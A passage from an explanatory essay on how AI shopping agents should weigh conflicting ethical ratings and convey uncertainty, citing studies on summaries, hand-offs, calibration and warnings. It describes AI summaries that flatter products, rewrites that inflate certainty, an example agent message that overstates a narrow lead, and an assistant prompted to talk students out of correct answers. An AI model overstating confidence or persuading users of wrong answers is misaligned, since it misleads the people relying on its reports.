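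| Correlation between the reports' errors | Worth in independent reports | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 69% |
| 1 (exact copies) | 1.00 | 65% |

Shao and colleagues then told four recent models to count only the earliest report from each source. When the reports were exact copies, this instruction improved Claude Haiku 5.5's answers. When the reports had independent errors, it made the answers of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol worse, by about as much as moving a correct probability 21 percentage points in the wrong direction. So an agent shouldn't discard a second score just because it comes from the same rater. If one score is based on a factory visit and the other on court records, both may deserve weight.

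*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that helper agents can also cause double counting if they share a model, a collection of documents or a tool.

### Summaries that lose the reservations

Many shops and travel sites now put an AI summary above their customer reviews. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared such summaries with 96,630 TripAdvisor reviews of 905 American hotels. On a scale from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was largest for hotels with low ratings or few reviews, where travellers most need to know about complaints.

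Holtz (2026), in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, calls the result striking but says one site and one summariser are not enough to show that AI always favours praise. Holtz also asks whether other measures of sentiment would give the same result. That is a fair question, because the study's software scores the positive and negative words in a text, so a paragraph that lists several mild compliments can score close to the maximum.

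Other evidence is mixed. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models it tested, which are now old, changed the framing in about 15 per cent of summaries. For Amazon reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. But in the same project, 70 people read either original reviews or AI summaries. They said they would buy the product in 52 per cent of cases after reading the reviews and 84 per cent after reading the summaries, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. These results show that a summary can change a shopper's decision, but not that it always makes a product sound better.

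Rewriting can also remove doubt from a single sentence. A rater might write that A's labour practices "appear good, although it did not name its subcontractors", and a model might shorten this to "A has good labour practices". Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Depending on the model and task, 12.5 to 75.3 per cent of the rewrites changed the degree of certainty. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it, though Llama 3.3 lowered it more often in the medical texts. The exact figures depend on another model's judgements of certainty, and people agree only loosely when they make such judgements.

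Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the certainty of 20 per cent of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40 per cent after five. For the scientific findings, most of the change came with the first paraphrase.

### Hand-offs that pass on only a verdict

In a purchase, one agent may collect ratings, another compare makers and a third pay. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent's uncertainty is lost when it passes on only its decision. In the paper's example, an agent chooses one of three search queries. It might give them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, or of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, but it sends the same query in both cases. If the options were three makers, the paying agent would receive the same name whether the choice was clear or nearly a three-way tie.

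A tidy format adds to the problem, because a complete order form looks checked even if nobody has checked it. In tests by Shi and colleagues, adding a signal of uncertainty to the hand-off reduced overconfidence in every model they tried. The most useful signal came from the first model's internal activity, but they compared the types of signal on only one small model. An agent usually can't read the internal activity of another company's model, so a stated probability is more practical.

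In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed a short news article through 100 chains of 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3 Flash. Each agent had to share the important parts with the next. Of the article's 26 details, about nine survived on average. The city's name always survived, but half of the hedges, such as "likely to increase", disappeared after one step. People who read texts from the end of such chains rated them as more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

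But hand-offs don't always inflate confidence. Ghafouri and Ferrara also started chains with ten versions of a text about sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain (2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10). All ten ended near 4.4, so the tentative versions became more confident and the confident ones less so. This is still bad for an agent that compares makers, because a guess and a well-tested result end up sounding equally certain.

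Better models and instructions can prevent much of this loss. In *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026), a strong model instructed to relay messages faithfully showed no such loss, while a weaker one did. But careful copying also preserves wrong scores. When the researchers planted errors in the weaker model's chains, 83 to 100 per cent of them remained three steps later.

### Reasons written after the choice

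The agent can truthfully justify ordering from either A or B without revealing how close the choice was. For A, it can say that two of the three raters prefer A and that A has the higher average score. For B, it can say that all three raters put B above average, while one puts A below average.

Models also tend to defend a choice once they have made it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, which of two latitudes was right for a city. They then asked again, often with advice from a supposed second model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1 per cent of the time when it could see its first answer, and 32.5 per cent when the researchers hid it. But it also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted its first answer. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in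 LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) describes a related bias, in which models credit the option they chose with good qualities and build a plausible but skewed case for it.

Asking a model for its reasons before its answer doesn't guarantee an honest account either. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), a study of choices about affordable housing, found that asking for reasons first changed between a fifth and more than a third of the main choices. A model may also note a flaw in a source and still endorse it, as happened with the impossible statistics. An explanation is therefore a poor substitute for a record of the evidence written before the agent chose.

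### Keeping the evidence attached

Such a record should give each score's source, date and reliability, and it should travel with the score. For the two makers, it might look like this, with invented details:

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for A | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Score for B | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.4 |
| Original source | Company reports | Company reports | Factory visits |
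| Date | March 2026 | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Correlation with true quality | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

As in the earlier weighted average, A has only a 25 per cent chance of being the better maker given these reliabilities, even before the agent accounts for the source that Raters 1 and 2 share. An agent that kept only the averages would have bought from A.

The agent also needs a rule for using the record. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models 500 scenarios in which sources disagreed, then swapped the sources' track records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5 per cent of the time, but the swap had no effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol identified it every time and always switched to the source with the better record. For two other Qwen models of the same size, supplementing a structured record with a principle for weighing evidence increased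 the effect of track records by 39 and 47 percentage points. A smaller model did not respond this way.

Next, the agent should follow citations to trace each score to the document or inspection that produced the information, and group scores that share an origin. Matching text is not enough to find these groups. Software that Metales and colleagues used to compare wording linked 92 per cent of lightly edited news reprints to their originals, but none of the versions rewritten by language models. Comparing the names in the articles identified most of the rewritten versions. When the researchers then showed the language model phi4 only one report from each group, the share of copied false claims it accepted fell from more than half to 9 per cent, while the share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points. If the scores in a group have partly separate errors, the agent should give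 each less weight instead of deleting all but one.

The agent should then carry a probability through each step. Suppose it infers from a certificate that a maker treats its workers well. The certificate has a 95 per cent chance of being genuine, a 90 per cent chance of covering the right factory, and an 80 per cent chance of reflecting real conditions there. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) gives two rules for chains like this. If the possible failures are independent, the agent multiplies:

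0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.68

If the failures may be related, the agent adds their chances (5, 10 and 20 per cent). The total chance of failure is then at most 35 per cent, so the argument has at least a 65 per cent chance of holding. Three steps that each look safe can therefore lead to a fairly weak conclusion. The agent can also use these figures to decide what to check. If the failures are independent, the argument has a 68 per cent chance of holding. Removing 80 per cent of the forged certificates raises that to only 71 per cent, while removing half of the errors about conditions raises it to 77 per cent.

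When an agent restates a result, it should claim no more than the evidence supports. It can write "Two of three raters score A higher" or, if it also keeps the assumptions behind the figure, "A has a 56 per cent chance of being the better maker". It shouldn't write "A is the more responsible maker". An instruction to preserve certainty isn't enough to prevent this. When Belem and colleagues added one to their prompts, along with instructions to keep the meaning and invent nothing, about 40 per cent of the rewrites still changed the certainty, though they no longer tended to raise it. The researchers suggest comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that differ in certainty. An agent could do the same whenever it shortens a record or passes it on.

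### Leaving one rater out

Before acting on a ranking, the agent can also remove each rater in turn and check whether the result changes. The last column of the table assumes noisy raters with equal reliability and independent errors.

| Rater left out | A's average | B's average | Leader | Chance that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.50 | A | 56% |
| Rater 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 | B | 40% |
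| Rater 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 | Tie | 50% |
| Rater 3 | 1.05 | 0.55 | A | 73% |

A would lose its lead if either of the two raters that favour it were removed. Its first place is therefore fragile, which the averages alone don't show, although this doesn't prove that B is better.

The test can mislead when raters share a source. If twelve raters all copied one company report, removing any one of them would change nothing, and the lead would look solid. The agent should therefore remove all raters that share a source together. If Raters 1 and 2 both relied on company reports, removing both leaves only Rater 3, and B leads 0.4 to −0.3.

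### Acting on 56 per cent

One could object that an agent always has to set its doubt aside at some point in order to choose. It can't place 56 per cent of an order for a single chair with A.

An agent has to commit to one seller when it places an order, but its record can still show how uncertain the choice was. If weak evidence favours A over B, both cost the same and no further check is worth doing, buying from A is the right decision, even though it will often turn out wrong. Gelman makes a similar distinction in *(Trying to) clear up a misunderstanding about decision analysis and significance testing* (2024). He does not want to ban p-values, but he opposes applying thresholds to them and recommends accepting uncertainty when summarising research.

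An agent that discards its uncertainty too early can also make a worse purchase. Suppose again that buying from the more responsible maker is worth £20 more to the user than buying from the other. If there is a 56 per cent chance that A is more responsible, choosing A over B is worth only (0.56 − 0.44) × £20, or £2.40, so the agent should buy from B if B is £5 cheaper. An agent that had recorded A as certainly more responsible would pay up to £20 extra for A.

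The same record affects later decisions. Suppose a court case then provides evidence that is three times as likely if B is the better maker. An agent that had stored a 56 per cent chance that A is better would lower it to 30 per cent and switch to B. An agent that had stored 99 per cent would lower it only to 97 per cent and order from A again.

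## How should the agent tell the user what it does not know?

An agent that keeps its evidence alongside its conclusion may end up with six scores, three sources and a 56 per cent chance that maker A is the more responsible one. The user will probably read only a sentence or two about this. The content of those sentences should depend partly on why the raters disagree and partly on how people react to expressed doubt.

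### Noise, values and gaming

A user may need to hear that the scores are noisy, that the raters value different things, or that someone may have gamed a score. Saying only that the ratings differ wouldn't help the user decide what to do, because that is true in all these cases.

| Problem | What the agent could write | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| The scores are noisy | "There is only about a 55 per cent chance that A treats its workers better than B does." | Accept the risk, pay for a check, or take the cheaper product |
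| The raters value different things | "A has the better environmental record, but B treats its workers better." | Decide which matters more |
| Someone may have gamed a score | "A chose and paid the inspector who certified it, and I found no independent test." | Ask for independent evidence or disregard the certificate |

An agent can mislead the user if it misdescribes its uncertainty. If it gives a probability when the raters value different things, the user might think more research would reveal the right answer, even though the answer depends on the user's own priorities. If it describes a gamed score as noisy, the user might assume the true quality is as likely to be above the score as below it, when it is probably below.

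The agent should also claim only what it knows. It can often find out who paid an inspector, but rarely whether the inspector cheated. In the Lean Screen dispute, it could have reported that the maker's certificate showed an SPF of 64 and that a consumer group's laboratory had measured 4, without accusing anyone of fraud.

### Ranges and vague hedges

A designer might worry that an agent will lose users' trust if it admits doubt. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using short texts like news articles. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read about unemployment in the UK, tigers in India or global warming. One group saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Another also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third saw the estimate with a statement that there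 was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". The table shows each group's average answers, where a higher number means more uncertainty or more trust.

| | Estimate only | With a range | With a vague hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | 4.14 | 4.78 | 5.82 |
| Trust in the number | 4.52 | 4.31 | 3.51 |
| Trust in the writers | 4.55 | 4.58 | 4.19 |

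The range made the number seem less certain but had no statistically significant effect on trust. The vague hedge lowered trust in the number by 0.75 standard deviations. A second experiment repeated these results for trust in the number, but the hedge did not significantly lower trust in the writers. A later study, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, also found that unquantified hedges reduced trust in the information more than ranges did. It advises against replacing a known range with a general statement that there is "some uncertainty".

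Readers may not be able to judge how much doubt there is from a number alone. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around a number, people did not find the number significantly more or less uncertain. They may not have known whether a range was wide or narrow for that kind of statistic. An agent can help by adding a comparison, such as "55 per cent, which is hardly better than a coin toss".

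Some readers will still react badly to being told about uncertainty. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review, describes studies of environmental health risks in which 25 to 49 per cent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20 per cent took it as the opposite. In small focus groups about breast cancer screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust in the information.

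But the agent shouldn't try to keep trust as high as possible. The unemployment range stayed within 5 per cent of the estimate, so readers had good reason to go on trusting the number. A recommendation with a 55 per cent chance of being right deserves much less trust, so a message that lowers the user's trust in it may be appropriate.

### Long explanations

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied how well people can judge a model's answer from its explanation. Across the main experiments, 301 people in the US read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, all now old models, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it gave to possible answers.

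The models' internal confidence and the readers' confidence were compared by how often a random right answer got higher confidence than a random wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement would score 1. The models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The models therefore had useful information about their own reliability that their explanations did not convey.

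In a second experiment, the explanations varied in length and began with words such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident in an answer when the wording sounded surer. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, while the shortest replies, which gave only the answer and how sure the model was, had about nine. An agent that adds three paragraphs about A's good conduct could therefore make the user more confident but no better informed.

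The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. Readers were much better at estimating whether the model was right in those cases, but their own answers to multiple-choice questions did not improve, probably because most of them didn't know enough to find a better answer. A shopper who learns that A is a doubtful choice has the same difficulty unless the agent also mentions B.

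### Advice that is always wrong

People might learn from experience how far to trust an agent. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Psychology students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of the questions with an assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. The assistant ran on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn.

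In the third experiment, the assistant was right about the first four questions for some students and wrong about all four for others. On the fifth question, it tried to persuade every student of a wrong answer. The researchers had chosen a question that the student had already answered correctly, and students' confidence in those answers averaged 95 per cent. The table shows how many students the assistant talked out of the right answer.

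| | Students saw the right answer after each question | Students got no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant right four times | 67% | 38% |
| Assistant wrong four times | 21% | 48% |

With feedback, students trusted the bad assistant much less. Without it, the assistant's record made no detectable difference, as the gap between 38 and 48 per cent was not statistically significant. An earlier experiment without feedback ended with a question the student felt unsure about. On that question, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 90 per cent of students, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 89 per cent.

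Users seldom get such feedback on credence attributes, but the agent can supply some of it. If a court finds that A underpaid its workers, or a certifier withdraws A's certificate, the agent should tell the users whose purchases it made from A.

When a user asks the agent why it chose A, it should also give the case for B. In the third experiment, a conversation with the assistant persuaded 42 per cent of students on the last question, compared with 17 per cent of those who saw only a one-line hint with its answer. An ordinary shopping agent may be less persuasive, since nobody has told it to win the argument, but its defence of A could still sway the user.

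### Can the agent rely on its own confidence?

The 56 per cent for maker A came from the raters' scores and a model of their errors. An agent could instead prompt its language model for a confidence estimate, but that estimate may not be a usable probability.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gave six sets of questions to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88 per cent confidence and were right 79 per cent of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions about science and reading, and most overconfident on hard questions. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they stated 34 per cent confidence but had only about a 10 per cent chance of being right.

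Newer models can also be badly overconfident. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it thought it had at least a 50 per cent chance of proving or disproving. Its average stated chance was 61.7 per cent, but it succeeded on only 10.3 per cent. The researchers also calculated its Brier score, a common measure of how good a set of probabilities is:

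Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and a lower score is better. The model scored 0.351. It would have scored 0.25 by stating a 50 per cent chance of success every time, and about 0.09 by stating 10.3 per cent every time.

Open conjectures are an extreme test, and the gap is probably larger because the model chose which problems to attempt. A model that picks problems it thinks it can solve will tend to pick ones whose difficulty it has underestimated, just as overrated makers are more likely to end up on a shortlist of highly rated ones.

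Overconfidence would matter less if models were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong, but the evidence that they are is mixed. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence consistently exceeded their success rate but was still useful for ranking their answers. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher when the answer was wrong.

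If an agent's more confident claims are more often right, a designer can recalibrate its confidence. For example, if only 70 per cent of the claims it called 90 per cent likely were right, it should report 70 per cent where it would have reported 90. This requires knowing which past claims were right. An agent can find that out for questions such as whether a certificate is still valid, but rarely for how a maker treats its workers.

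Sometimes the honest answer is that the agent doesn't know. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall, measures how often models guess instead:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported the rate as 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for GPT-6.2 Sol at maximum effort. A few weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

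The formula leaves out the questions a model gets right, so a rate of 59 per cent doesn't mean that 59 per cent of all answers are wrong. The published scores imply that Claude Opus 5.5 gets about 65 of every 100 questions right and 17 wrong, while Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58 right and 5 wrong. Claude gets more questions right, but about one in five of its full answers is wrong, compared with about one in 13 of Gemini's.

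An agent's guesses from memory matter less when it can easily look up the evidence. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six agents 41 questions about invented financial documents. When the folder also held irrelevant documents, accuracy fell from 89 to 78 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and from 85 to 68 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sánchez reports that models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, though some of the study's conclusions depend on how its software graded the answers. Newer versions of both models are now available.

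An agent should base any probability it states on both the scores and what it knows about the raters. If it can't find out who issued a certificate, "I could not find the issuer" is more useful to the user than "I am 80 per cent confident that the certificate is genuine".

### Three messages about maker A

Suppose that A and B charge the same price, and the user has asked the agent to buy from the more responsible maker. The agent could overstate its case:

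> I've chosen A, the more responsible maker. Independent raters score it well above average.

The first sentence presents a narrow lead in the ratings as a fact about conduct, and the second leaves out Rater 3, who rated A below average. The user would have no reason to consider B.

A more cautious agent might add a disclaimer:

> I've chosen A. Please note that ratings can vary and may not reflect a company's actual conduct.

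This disclaimer would be just as true if every rater had agreed about A. When a disclaimer is equally likely to appear on good and bad choices, the user learns nothing from it about this purchase. It may protect the agent's provider from complaints, but the user can't act on it.

A better message gives the reasons for doubt:

> I've chosen A over B, but there is only about a 55 per cent chance that A is the more responsible maker. Two raters prefer A, but Rater 3 puts it below average. If Rater 3 visited the factories and the other two only read company reports, I would switch to B, which costs the same.

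The user can see from the 55 per cent that A isn't worth paying much extra for. A user who knows and trusts Rater 3 can overrule the agent. The condition at the end identifies the fact most worth checking. If the agent already knows that only Rater 3 visited the factories, it should simply choose B.

In the message, the agent rounds 56 per cent to "roughly 55" because the exact figure depends on assumptions about the raters' errors. With the shared error in the earlier example, the chance was 53 per cent. The agent shouldn't replace the number with "slightly more likely", since readers may assign quite different probabilities to those words.

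This message has nearly 60 words, too many for a phone notification. "A, narrowly over B (about 55 per cent). Rater 3 disagrees." keeps most of the useful information in 11 words, and the user can open the full message for the rest.

### Small purchases and absent users

For a box of pens, even 11 words may be too many. If a user makes 200 small purchases a year and spends 20 seconds reading about each, that takes more than an hour. The agent could instead send a monthly summary that lists only the purchases where the evidence was weak or the raters strongly disagreed.

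But small purchases can add up. A £5 bag of coffee every week costs £260 a year, so the agent should explain a standing order as carefully as it would a single £260 purchase. After that, it can say nothing about each delivery until something changes, such as a certificate expiring or a new rater placing the maker below average.

If the user is away when the agent makes a purchase, the agent should report a doubtful choice while the user can still cancel the order or return the product. If the shop accepts returns for only 14 days, a monthly summary could easily come too late.

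The agent should tell the user about safety doubts right away, whatever the product's price, rather than saving them for a summary. If a sunscreen fails a laboratory test after the agent has bought it, the user may already be relying on it at the beach.

### What to keep for later

The full record can contain much more than the message to the user. Sánchez proposes giving every claim a "receipt" that links it to the specific evidence behind it. Someone with no access to the model can then check what an answer rested on, although the receipt doesn't explain why the model gave that answer. The study did not test whether receipts make agents more accurate.

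The receipt for "Rater 3 puts it below average" would be a dated copy of Rater 3's score for A. A link might not be enough, because raters sometimes rewrite old scores, as Refinitiv did. The agent should also save the price and scores of B, the assumptions behind the 55 per cent, and any check it considered but skipped.

The record should include the exact message the user received. If the user later complains about A, this will show whether the agent mentioned Rater 3 before the return period ended. The record should also include the probability the agent stated. If the truth about enough purchases becomes known, someone can calculate the agent's Brier score and recalibrate the agent.

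But if a fact could change the user's decision, it belongs in the message. An agent doesn't meet its duty to inform the user by putting a serious doubt in a file the user will probably never open.

### Do people ignore warnings?

Careful messages may be wasted if people ignore warnings. Jones and colleagues told students that the advisor "may not always be correct" and asked them to think critically. In the first experiment, some students then watched the advisor get four questions wrong, with the right answer shown after each. On a fifth question, which they were unsure about, 61 per cent of these students still accepted its answer. Every student received the warning, so the study can't show whether it had any effect, but most of these students followed a bad advisor despite it.

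That warning was the same for good and bad assistants, so it gave students no reason to distrust theirs in particular. Participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues did become less confident when an answer began with "I am not sure". People seem to pay attention to doubt expressed about a specific answer, at least in an experiment that asks them to judge that answer.

An agent can make its warnings more informative by using them sparingly. Suppose that 10 of a user's 100 purchases rest on doubtful evidence. If the agent puts a warning on all 100, a purchase with a warning has a 10 per cent chance of being doubtful, the same as if there were no warnings. If it warns about 15 purchases, including nine of the doubtful ones, a purchase with a warning has a 60 per cent chance of being doubtful, and one without has about a 1 per cent chance.

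Some users will ignore even a good warning, so the agent should consider what happens if they do. With A and B, a user who ignores the warning loses little, because both makers charge the same and the agent has already picked the one slightly more likely to be better. A warning is not enough for a product like the heater with the unconfirmed safety certificate, because a user who ignores the warning could have a fire.
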